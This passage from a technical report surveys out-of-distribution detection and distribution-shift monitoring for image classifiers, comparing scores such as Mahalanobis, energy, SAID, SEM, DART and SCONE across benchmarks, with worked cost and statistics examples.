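s(x) = Σₖ (dₖ)² / λₖ

Here dₖ is how far the input's features deviate from the class average along direction k, and λₖ is the variance of the training photographs along that direction. An artefact that moves the features by 6 units adds 36 to the score if the variance in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 36. If lighting and skin tone already make the training photographs vary widely along some direction, and black ink moves the features along the same direction, the ink adds little to the score.

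The formula for nearest-neighbour distance does not include variance, but something similar could happen. Training pictures are spread out along a high-variance direction, so a picture shifted in that direction may still be close to one of them.

Anthony and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how well each direction separated lesion-like colours from other colours. Directions with higher variance tended to separate them better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47), so the explanation is probably incomplete. It does fit a result from the critique, in which Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they did so, even though the altered matrix described the familiar data less accurately.

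#### Two remedies

The first remedy was to vary brightness, contrast and saturation randomly during training. Mild variation improved nearest-neighbour detection for all ink colours, to 90.1% for red and 77.3% for the others. With softmax probability, it raised AUROC by three points for the other colours but lowered it by six for red. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

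The second remedy worked better. The researchers found the five directions that best separated the two groups of colours, and removed them from the features before computing the score:

a_new = (I − UUᵀ) a

The columns of U are the five directions. Removing them raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 63.6% to 75.8% for the other ink colours and left it at about 77% for red. Removing ten directions instead lowered the AUROC for red ink to 53.7%. XOOD-M, another feature method, got worse even when only five were removed.

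Finding the directions requires examples of artefacts in different colours. The researchers found the directions using colour charts and then applied the correction to ink, so the correction can transfer from one kind of artefact to another. But a developer who has never seen any such artefact can't make the correction, and an unexpected change in texture or shape might need different directions.

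Of the 40 methods, only a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then tries to restore the original, avoided the drop on all three skin benchmarks. It took almost five seconds per image, while the Mahalanobis score took 12 milliseconds.

The published figures are also best cases, because the researchers picked the best settings separately for each kind of artefact. For the Mahalanobis score, the main setting is the layer that supplies the features, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A developer without inked photographs can't know which layer to choose.

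### The strongest results of 2026

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest recent results on ImageNet in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For each of several layers of a trained classifier, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes the layer's activity using only a few active features at a time. Their detector, SAID, compares an input's description at each layer with the average description for the predicted class. It then averages the similarity over the layers and flags the input if the result is low.

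The table gives averages over eight collections of unfamiliar classes, for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ResNet-50.

| Score | ViT, AUROC | ViT, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.8% | 90.5% | 87.1% | 40.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.4% | 35.2% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.4% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 34.1% |
| ViM | 89.3% | 36.0% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
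| SAID | 92.4% | 26.4% | 89.6% | 30.5% |

The classifier matters as much as the score. At this threshold, the energy score does fairly well on the ResNet but is nearly useless on the transformer, while the Mahalanobis score does much better on the transformer. ViM is the safest of the older scores here because it does well on both classifiers.

SAID's average on the transformer covers eight collections, three of which are easy because their handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without those three, SAID's average AUROC is 88.9%, and its lead over the best older score in the comparison shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.4. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are closely related to ImageNet's, its AUROC is only 72.6% and it accepts 83.8% of the unfamiliar pictures.

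Using several layers improved SAID on every collection tested. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in the earlier layers, while NINCO, a collection of carefully checked new classes, stood out most in the last layer. This agrees with the measurements by Wang and colleagues described earlier, and suggests that relying on a single layer is risky when the kind of shift is unknown.

A method that needs less computation can improve the energy score on newer networks. *Ranked Activation Shift* sorts each training picture's final features by size, then averages the values at each rank across all the pictures. For a new input, it replaces the largest feature with the average largest value, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, then computes energy as usual. This keeps the order of the features but removes unusual sizes. On a ConvNeXt-B classifier, FPR95 fell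 from 93.3% to 45.3%. The method needs no tuning, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

Diffusion models have improved too. The critique found that one trained on ImageNet failed badly at recognising Textures as unfamiliar. *DUO* (2026), which uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 pixels, reaches an AUROC of 81.3% on Textures and 95.2% on photographs of house numbers. Its average of 88.2% is well above the previous best of 73.2%, but it covers only these two collections and can't be compared directly with SAID's.

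The hardest test comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which takes unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. These pictures show objects that belong to none of the thousand classes but that people had wrongly given one of those labels. For example, ImageNet labels a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an "electric ray". Annotators checked 2,597 candidates and kept the 655 for which they could agree on a specific class outside the list.

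These pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different camera or style. They are also hard by design, since each had already misled a person. No combination of classifier and detector achieved an FPR95 below 51%. The best result for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%, using a DINOv3 backbone and a variant of the Mahalanobis score. A developer whose users will submit close relatives of the known classes should expect an FPR95 closer to these figures than to SAID's average of 26.4%.

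## Testing classification and flagging together

The detection results above mostly compare familiar photographs with unknown classes. A test of the whole system also needs known classes in new styles, such as the sketch of a horse, and a rule for scoring the detector when it flags them. In their survey, Yang and colleagues take generalisation into account by defining the detector's task as finding the inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

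### Full-spectrum detection

Yang and colleagues' full-spectrum benchmarks divide the test pictures into four groups. In their digits benchmark, a small network learns to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

| Group | Test pictures | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, training style | 10,000 MNIST digits | Accept |
| Known classes, new style | 26,032 photographed house numbers, 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection | Accept |
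| Near unknown classes | Letters and clothing on a similar plain background | Flag |
| Far unknown classes | Textures, objects and scenes | Flag |

AUROC and FPR95 work as before, except that the first two groups together count as familiar. As a result, 78% of the familiar pictures in this benchmark are in a new style.

#### Dividing out the style

Yang and colleagues also propose a score for such tests, called SEM. They describe a picture's features x as a combination of content x_s and style x_n, and assume that the two are independent:

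p(x) = p(x_s) · p(x_n)

Dividing by the style likelihood then leaves only the content:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log [ p(x) / p(x_n) ]

SEM is high for familiar content, so the detector flags pictures with low SEM. Some invented likelihoods illustrate what the division should achieve for a classifier trained on photographs of horses.

| Picture | Content, p(x_s) | Style, p(x_n) | Product, p(x) | Ratio, p(x)/p(x_n) |
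|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sketch of a horse | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| Photograph of a bicycle | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Sketch of a bicycle | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

The product gives the horse sketch and the bicycle photograph the same value, so no threshold on p(x) can accept one and flag the other. The ratio separates both horses from both bicycles.

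Yang and colleagues estimate p(x) from the network's final features and p(x_n) from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in its first layer. They fit both with Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions. They also fine-tune the network so that the first-layer statistics of training pictures cluster more tightly, away from those of artificially blended pictures.

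Independence is a strong assumption. If content and style are related, the ratio equals p(x_s | x_n), which measures how usual the content is *for that style*. If a training set contained photographs of horses and guitars but sketches only of guitars, a sketch of a horse would look unusual, even though the training set contains both horses and sketches.

The cancellation also requires the final features to contain the same style information as the first layer. If later layers have discarded some of it, the division removes too much. A picture in a very strange style has a tiny p(x_n), so dividing by it can make the picture look familiar whatever it contains.

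#### Results with and without new styles

The table gives AUROC on all three benchmarks. In the objects benchmark, models train on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the new styles are corrupted pictures and pictures from ImageNet. The COVID-19 benchmark, described earlier, uses chest X-rays from several hospitals.

| Benchmark and unknown classes | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
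| Digits, near | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, far | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Objects, near | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Objects, far | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| COVID-19, near | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| COVID-19, far | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM is best in five of the six rows. Softmax and energy do worse than guessing on near classes in the digits and COVID-19 benchmarks, so they rank known classes in a new style as more unusual than unknown classes. With SEM, the detector accepts only 2.2% of the CT images when it accepts 95% of the chest X-rays.

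However, SEM's advantage depends on the test including new styles. Without the house numbers and the second handwriting collection, energy reaches an AUROC of 99.5% on near classes and 99.8% on far ones, while SEM gets about 94% on both. SEM also accepts 53% of the far pictures at the usual threshold, compared with 0.4% for energy. These results are consistent with the division sometimes removing too much. Energy would be the better choice for a system that only receives one style.

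The style likelihood alone does even better than energy on this reduced test, with an AUROC of 99.8% on near classes and almost 100% on far ones. So a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising MNIST's white strokes on black, without any information about the known classes. Yang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the older test measures the wrong thing.

Their breakdown of SEM also shows that dividing by p(x_n) helps less than the derivation suggests. On the full digits benchmark, p(x) alone reaches 87.3% on near classes, and the division adds only 1.2 points. It adds 8.9 points on far classes, but the style likelihood alone scores 72.6% there, about three points more than SEM. They also seem to have chosen the number of components in each mixture by its score on this benchmark, so the published figures may be slightly optimistic.

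### OpenOOD v1.5

A larger test on ImageNet gives a better idea of how established detectors perform. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods. For the full-spectrum version, they added three kinds of shifted picture to the 45,000 familiar photographs: 10,000 corrupted photographs, the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and the newer photographs in ImageNetV2. The unknown classes come from SSB-Hard and NINCO (near) and from iNaturalist, Textures and a set of web photographs (far).

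AUROC on near classes fell by more than ten points for most methods. The table shows three scores for an ordinary ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
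| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Softmax does worse on the shifted pictures than these averages suggest. If the test pools all the pictures, an AUROC of 76.0% on the original photographs and 60.8% on the mixture implies about 47% on the shifted pictures alone. In that case, softmax can't tell a painting of a known class from a photograph of an unknown one.

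MOS, which first sorts pictures into broad groups and then into classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. SHE combined with AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of each picture, had the best result, 69.7% on near classes. This was 8.5 points more than SHE with ordinary training, but AugMix made no difference on far classes. Two years later, *ClusterMine* (2025) still described detectors' robustness to covariate shift as insufficiently explored.

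Zhang and colleagues want detectors to accept the shifted pictures, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something new. But their ResNet-50 labels only about 35% of those pictures correctly, a figure implied by its accuracy of 76.2% on the original photographs and 54.4% on both sets combined. A detector with a perfect score on this benchmark would accept all the shifted pictures, and the ResNet-50 would mislabel about two thirds of them.

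### Known and unknown classes under the same conditions

In full-spectrum tests, only the known classes change their appearance, but fog on a road covers unfamiliar objects as well as cars. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested shifts that affect both by applying the same 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, to ImageNet pictures and to five collections of unknown classes. They used each corruption at its strongest standard level.

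| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM falls from slightly better than softmax to much worse than random guessing. Lee and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour distance and ViM both rely on stored information about the training features, which no longer describes the familiar images once they are corrupted.

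The collapse isn't universal. On CIFAR-100 with another network, nearest-neighbour distance, a feature score, fell from 81.2% to 65.4% but stayed above softmax, which fell from 75.3% to 61.6%. That network had been trained with AugMix, which may have made its features less sensitive to corruption. A developer should test a feature score under the expected conditions before relying on it.

DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, avoids stored training data. It estimates what familiar and unfamiliar pictures currently look like from the inputs that are arriving:

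1. Score the first batch of pictures with softmax, split it into two groups at the most natural break in the scores, and average the features in each group. This gives a familiar centre and an unfamiliar one.
2. Score each later picture by its relative distance to the two centres.
3. Split each batch by this score, drop outlying pictures, and move each centre part of the way towards the new average of its group.
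4. Average the scores from several layers, because different corruptions affect different layers.

With d_fam and d_unf for the distances to the familiar and unfamiliar centres, the score is:

s(x) = d_fam / (d_fam + d_unf)

A bad first split can leave the two centres swapped, so DART regularly compares them with the softmax scores and swaps them back if necessary.

This procedure needs a stream of inputs with enough unfamiliar ones to define a centre. In the main tests, half of every batch was unfamiliar, far more than most systems would receive. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% is unfamiliar, if the centres start in good positions. DART also assumes that the unfamiliar inputs resemble one another. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five unknown collections together, AUROC fell to 68.1%. So DART is promising for something like a fixed camera, where the surroundings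 limit what can appear, but less so for a website where people can upload anything.

### Detectors on PACS and similar benchmarks

None of these tests checks whether the classifier is right about the pictures that the detector accepts. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, measured this by adding detectors to the usual held-out-domain procedure. They wanted the detectors to accept pictures in a new style when the classifier can classify them correctly, and flag the rest.

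The study used 32 held-out domains from six benchmarks: PACS, Office-Home, VLCS, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and SVIRO. For each domain, it trained nine classifiers. Seven used different training methods (ERM and six domain generalisation methods), and the other two were vision transformers trained with ERM. It then applied nine detection scores to each classifier, for a total of 2,592 experiments.

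The threshold always accepted 95% of validation pictures from the source domains. The researchers then measured coverage, here the share of target pictures that the detector accepts, and the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy on accepted target pictures − accuracy on all target pictures

For example, when cartoons were held out of PACS, an ERM classifier correctly classified all nine of the cartoons with the lowest nearest-neighbour scores, but only two of the nine with the highest. The table gives medians over the held-out domains and classifiers, with gains in percentage points.

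| Score | PACS, gain | PACS, coverage | Terra Incognita, gain | Terra Incognita, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 11 | 66% | 32 | 37% |
| ViM | 9 | 66% | 28 | 41% |
| Largest logit | 9 | 80% | 5 | 85% |
| Softmax | 7 | 84% | 4 | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 80% | 5 | 62% |

The better scores detect errors on pictures in a new style, although their designers meant them to detect unknown classes. Mahalanobis distance is a poor choice for this purpose, since on PACS it flags a fifth of the pictures for a gain of one point.

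With nearest-neighbour distance, the threshold that flags 5% of familiar pictures also flags a third of the target pictures in PACS and almost two thirds of those in Terra Incognita. Results vary a lot between domains and classifiers. On PACS, the 90% range for nearest-neighbour distance is 1 to 18 points for gain and 56% to 95% for coverage.

Flagging sometimes restores the accuracy the classifier had on familiar pictures. With nearest-neighbour distance, the median accuracy on accepted PACS pictures equals the familiar accuracy. On Terra Incognita, accuracy on accepted pictures is still 8 points below the familiar accuracy, even after the large gain, and with softmax the gap is 38 points. The gains are small on the other two benchmarks, at about 2 points on VLCS and 3 or 4 points on DomainNet with the better scores.

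#### What the trade-off costs

A gain at lower coverage is only worth having if the flags are cheap enough. With a for accuracy on the accepted pictures and c for coverage, the total penalty for N pictures is:

N · [ c · (1 − a) · C_error + (1 − c) · C_flag ]

The earlier example can be repeated with 100 pictures in a new style, on which the classifier is again 80% accurate and each error has a penalty of 10. If nearest-neighbour distance is used for flagging, the PACS medians imply that the classifier answers 66 pictures with 91% accuracy, making about 6 errors. With softmax, it answers 84 with 87% accuracy, making about 11 errors.

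| Policy | Flag costs 1 | Flag costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 200 | 200 |
| Flag all | 100 | 300 |
| Flag by nearest-neighbour distance | 93 | 161 |
| Flag by softmax | 125 | 157 |

These totals are only illustrative, because the median gain and the median coverage may come from different experiments and the 80% is an assumption. They still show how the choice of score can depend on the penalty for a flag. Nearest-neighbour distance has the lower total when the penalty is 1, softmax has a slightly lower total when it is 3, and the two are equal at about 2.8.

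When each flag carries a penalty of 1, softmax does worse than flagging everything, and even nearest-neighbour distance reduces the total penalty by only 7 points out of 100. A developer who can hire reviewers cheaply might reasonably skip the detector and send them every picture in the new style.

The same point applies more strongly to Terra Incognita, where ERM's accuracy was about 46% in the results given earlier. Adding the median gain of 32 points, the largest in the study, gives 78% accuracy at 37% coverage. If each flag carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty is about 144, compared with 100 for flagging everything, so the classifier isn't worth using. It would be worth using if each flag carried a penalty of 3, since the total would be about 270, compared with 300 for flagging everything.

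The comparison between scores also depends on the shared threshold rule. When Müller and colleagues varied the threshold, ViM and the largest logit gave similar accuracy at the same coverage. Much of the difference between them in the table therefore comes from where the 95% rule places each threshold. If a score flags too few inputs, a developer could lower its threshold before switching to another score.

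#### Setting the threshold by expected errors

Müller and colleagues tried to choose a threshold that would preserve the classifier's familiar accuracy in a new style. Using only familiar data, they trained a small model to convert each score into an estimated chance of error:

s_new(x) = P(label is wrong | s(x))

The conversion can't reverse the order of the scores, so a picture that looked more unusual before still has the higher estimated error. If the classifier is 95% accurate on familiar pictures, the detector accepts inputs with an estimated error of at most 5%. The conversion could also supply the error probability used in Chow's rule.

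Flagging inputs with ViM kept accuracy at or above its level on familiar data in most cases, but coverage was low. Flagging with the largest logit allowed higher coverage but often missed that level, particularly on Terra Incognita. The researchers call the approach tentative because accuracy on some domains still fell well short.

#### Adding unknown classes

For 16 of the held-out domains, the test also included pictures of unknown classes in the same style, such as sketches of things that are not in PACS. Their share of the test ranged from 0% to 25%. Any class the model assigns to such a picture is wrong, so a detector that catches them should show a larger gain as their share rises.

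Suppose a quarter of the test pictures given to the classifier from the example above belong to unknown classes. Its accuracy over all pictures falls from 80% to 60%. If softmax accepted pictures from unknown classes as often as those from known ones, accuracy on accepted pictures would fall from 87% to about 65%, only 5 points above the accuracy over all pictures. If it flagged every picture from an unknown class, accuracy on accepted pictures would stay at 87%, a gain of 27 points.

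The gain rose fastest for ViM, and this advantage was statistically significant in a regression across all the classifiers. Nearest-neighbour distance showed the same tendency, but its results varied too much to be sure. Softmax and the largest logit gained less. Feature scores therefore seem the better choice when new classes are likely to appear along with the new style, although logit scores are competitive when all the classes are known. The same feature scores failed on the corrupted ImageNet tests, which is a reason for caution.

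#### No advantage from domain generalisation training

Müller and colleagues found no sign that training a classifier to ignore style makes its accepted answers more accurate. At the 95% threshold, none of the six domain generalisation methods (Fish, Group DRO, SD, SagNet, Mixup and VREx) was consistently and significantly more accurate on accepted pictures than ERM. The same was true without any flagging, which agrees with the DomainBed results.

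Methods with equal accuracy on accepted pictures may still differ in coverage, and one that accepted more pictures at the same accuracy would still be useful. The study also didn't include weight averaging or the methods designed for CLIP, which have the best record against ERM. Its finding applies to older methods that had little advantage over ERM to begin with.

### Training for both aims

All the detectors above work with a finished classifier, apart from a few like MOS. Another approach is to train one network to classify shifted pictures correctly and to flag unknown classes. Bai and colleagues propose a method for this called SCONE. It needs labelled familiar pictures and a collection of unlabelled pictures from the place where the system will operate, which they call "wild" data and describe as a mixture:

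P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_familiar + π_c · P_covariate + π_s · P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of images that show known classes in new conditions, and π_s is the share that show unknown classes. A deployed camera could collect such data at almost no cost, but the images would not have labels showing which part of the data they belong to.

WOODS, the detection method mentioned at the beginning of the report, flags a picture when its energy E(x) is above zero. It trains the network to flag as many wild pictures as possible, while flagging at most 5% of the labelled familiar ones and keeping the classification error low. This works if everything unusual in the wild data belongs to an unknown class. If the mixture also contains known classes in new conditions, WOODS learns to flag those too. Raising their energy lowers all their logits, so the classifier also gets worse at labelling them.

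SCONE changes one constraint. It requires the familiar pictures to have energy below a negative margin η, instead of merely below zero:

minimise the share of wild pictures with E(x) ≤ 0

subject to: at most 5% of familiar pictures have E(x) ≥ η, and the classification error stays below a fixed limit

Familiar pictures now have to fall well inside the accepted region. If a noisy picture of a horse has features close to those of a clean one, its energy can't be much higher, so it is accepted too. Lower energy also means larger logits, which should help the classifier label the picture correctly.

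Bai and colleagues prove a simple version of this for two classes. They assume that every shifted picture lies within a distance δ of a familiar picture of the same class in feature space, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the familiar pictures all meet the constraints, the network classifies and accepts every shifted picture correctly whenever:

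η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

With L = 1 and δ = 2, the margin has to be below about −1.69. The closeness assumption is plausible for mild noise but more doubtful for sketches, whose features can be far from those of any photograph.

#### Results with noisy pictures

In the main experiment, the familiar classes come from CIFAR-10, the new condition is added noise, and the unknown classes come from photographs of house numbers. Half of the wild pictures are noisy and a tenth show unknown classes. The first row gives results for ordinary training with the energy score.

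| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| WOODS (no margin) | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 95.0% | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| SCONE, η = −50 | 94.8% | 84.6% | 19.2% |

WOODS is excellent at detection but loses over 20 points of accuracy on noisy pictures compared with ordinary training. With a margin of η = −10, SCONE beats ordinary training at both detection and accuracy on noisy pictures. It still accepts about five times as many unknown pictures as WOODS, and a larger margin makes detection worse without improving accuracy.

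Bai and colleagues choose the margin without labels, by checking what share of the pictures in a separate wild sample the detector flags. With no margin it flags 58%, close to the 60% that are noisy or unknown. The share is still 56% at η = −2 but drops to 17% at η = −10, presumably because the detector no longer flags most of the noisy pictures. They pick the margin at which this drop occurs.

SCONE's benefit depends on the kind of shift. With frosted-glass blur, accuracy rises from 38.2% under WOODS to 69.3% under SCONE. Defocus blur hardly affects the classifier, so accuracy is about 95% with both methods, but the share of unknown pictures accepted rises from 0.9% under WOODS to 11.2% under SCONE. If a classifier already performs well under the new conditions, the margin would weaken detection without improving accuracy.

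On a hundred ImageNet classes, SCONE raises accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.5% to 65.3% compared with WOODS, but FPR95 also rises, from 10.5% to 27.1%. The classifier still mislabels 34.7% of the noisy pictures. If each error carries a penalty of 10, answering 100 of them would give a total penalty of about 347, far more than flagging them all at either of the flagging penalties used above. SCONE is designed to accept known classes, in line with the full-spectrum ideal, and its detector has no separate way to flag noisy pictures that the classifier will get wrong.

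SCONE also averages 86.4% on the held-out domains of PACS, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed. It gains almost six points on cartoons but scores 77.3% on sketches, about two points below ERM. Its detection is also worst on sketches, where it accepts 17.8% of the unknown pictures, compared with 0.6% for cartoons. If SCONE's wild data included the held-out style, as the method intends, it was doing domain adaptation and had an advantage over the DomainBed methods, which didn't use data from the held-out domain.

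#### Later methods

Several later methods keep the same mixture of wild data. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) uses graph theory to explain when unlabelled pictures can help with both tasks. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, adds active learning, in which the system asks people to label selected pictures. This takes more work than using only unlabelled data, but a few labels could settle whether an unusual picture shows a known class, which the mixture alone leaves unclear. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to conditions that change over time.

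Other methods adapt vision-language models such as CLIP. *T-QPM* (2026) trains with a sum of three losses:

L = L_familiar + λ_cov · L_cov + λ_temp · L_temp

The first loss covers ordinary familiar data. L_cov is the average difference between the detector's score for a picture and its score for a corrupted copy, so the detector learns to ignore the corruption. L_temp penalises changes from one period to the next in the approximate share of pictures that score below a threshold. This makes sense if the true share is steady, but it could make the detector less accurate if many more unknown classes began to appear.

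*ΔEnergy* (2025) lowers the similarity between a picture and its best-matching class name, and measures how much the energy changes. The change tends to be large for known classes, so a small change is a reason to flag the picture. Training the model to increase a lower bound on this change is also meant to improve accuracy in new styles. The paper reports AUROC 10% to 25% higher than that of recent methods.

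### Whether the aims conflict

The evidence for a conflict is strongest for methods that train on outliers. In SCONE's main experiment, Outlier Exposure accepted only 0.8% of the unknown pictures, but the classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures was 37.6%, half that of ordinary training. This was partly because the "outliers" came from wild data in which half the pictures were noisy examples of known classes, so the method trained the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on pictures it was later supposed to classify.

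The domain generalisation methods IRM, VREx and Mixup raised accuracy on noisy pictures by two to four points over ordinary training, but made the energy score worse at detecting unknown classes. With house numbers as the unknown classes, FPR95 rose from 35.6% to between 55.9% and 97.3%.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports a similar pattern among leading detection methods, which all generalise less well than the plain softmax baseline. The paper argues that this trade-off is avoidable. Detection methods train a network to be uncertain about unusual inputs, and this uncertainty spreads to known classes in new styles. The paper's method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, separates the uncertainty used for detection from the classifier's ability to generalise. The paper reports that this method achieved the best detection results in its comparison without losing accuracy under covariate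 shift.

AugMix is also evidence against an unavoidable conflict between generalisation and detection. In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, it improved SHE's detection of near unknown classes and raised the classifier's accuracy on the full-spectrum pictures from 54.4% to 57.5%. PixMix, another way of altering the training pictures, raised accuracy by almost as much but lowered GradNorm's AUROC on near classes from 62.7% to 61.1%, so a method that improves generalisation does not necessarily help every detector.

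Whether classification and flagging conflict probably depends on what the detector is meant to flag. A detector of new classes can share the features that let the classifier ignore style, but a detector of new styles can't. This is a reason to keep the two detectors separate, as Wang and colleagues proposed.

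## Watching a deployed system for a shift in its inputs

A developer can use the detectors described so far to decide whether to withhold the answer for one image. The detectors' scores can also show whether the whole stream of images has changed since training. A detector that is poor at flagging single images can still be good enough to detect a change in the stream.

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are sketches. Its detector flags 5% of photographs and 60% of sketches, so on average it flags 47.5 of the 950 photographs and 30 of the sketches. About 61% of the flagged images are therefore photographs flagged by mistake.

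The overall flag rate is 7.75%, however, and the developer expected 5%. If all 1,000 images were photographs, the flag rate would have a standard error of:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1000) = 0.69%

The observed rate is therefore about four standard errors above the expected rate, which would almost never happen by chance. The developer can be confident that the stream has changed, even without knowing which images are responsible.

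The calculation assumes that the 5% is exact. If the developer set the threshold on only 606 validation images, as in the PACS run, the true rate for photographs is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points, and the excess is only about 2.5 standard errors. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If they arrived as groups of ten nearly identical video frames, they would carry about as much information as 100 separate images, and the excess would be only 1.3 standard errors.

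A real shift may do little harm. If a classifier is 95% accurate on photographs and 77% accurate on sketches, its accuracy on a stream of 95% photographs and 5% sketches is 94.1%, less than one point below its accuracy on photographs alone.

### Comparing two samples

Counting flags ignores how far each score was from the threshold. A two-sample test compares whole distributions instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

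D = max over z: | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

F_old(z) is the share of familiar validation images with a value of at most z, and F_new(z) is the same share for the new images. A classifier with seven classes gives seven softmax probabilities per image, so the developer can run seven tests, one per class. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the level of each test at 5%/7, or about 0.7%.

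Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of summarising images before such a test. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures by adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes and removing examples of one class, then drew samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the share of shifts detected by three approaches. The domain classifier is a network trained to distinguish old images from new ones. It detects a shift if it does better than guessing on images it was not trained on.

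| New images | Softmax outputs | Raw pixels | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Softmax outputs worked best overall, which is convenient because deployed classifiers already produce them. But small or partial shifts were hard to detect. When all the images had changed, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts using 100 images and 84% using 1,000. When only 10% had changed, it detected 25% and 54%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when so few images have changed.

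These tests also detect harmless differences. The test detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another experiment, the classifier trained on pictures of 100 objects taken from one range of angles, then received pictures taken from the opposite range. The test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

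### Repeated checks and false alarms

A deployed system needs repeated checks. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a developer runs it on 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Some common monitoring tools raise many false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no shift. One detector was the population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in credit scoring. At its usual threshold of 0.2, it raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The alarms at 50 records are unsurprising, because with ten histogram bins, random variation alone gives each feature an average index of about 0.18, close to the threshold. Singh also recommends the Bonferroni correction for reducing false alarms, but the paper's tables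 show identical counts with and without it.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated what happens when ordinary confidence bounds are recalculated as data arrives. A bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it repeatedly, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks kept the overall chance within the limit, but made the bounds too loose to be useful.

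Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that are all correct together with high probability:

P( Lₜ ≤ true value, for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer can then check after every image and stop at any time, but each bound is somewhat looser than one designed for a single check.

Confidence sequences don't remove the need for independent data. For example, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that thresholds set on shuffled data gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real streams in their natural order. Thresholds set on data in the natural order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find the problem they were meant to detect. A developer should therefore test a monitor on old data in its original order before relying on it.

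### Tests for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether the shift raises the error, whatever kind of shift it is. Their test raises an alarm when:

Lₜ > U + ε

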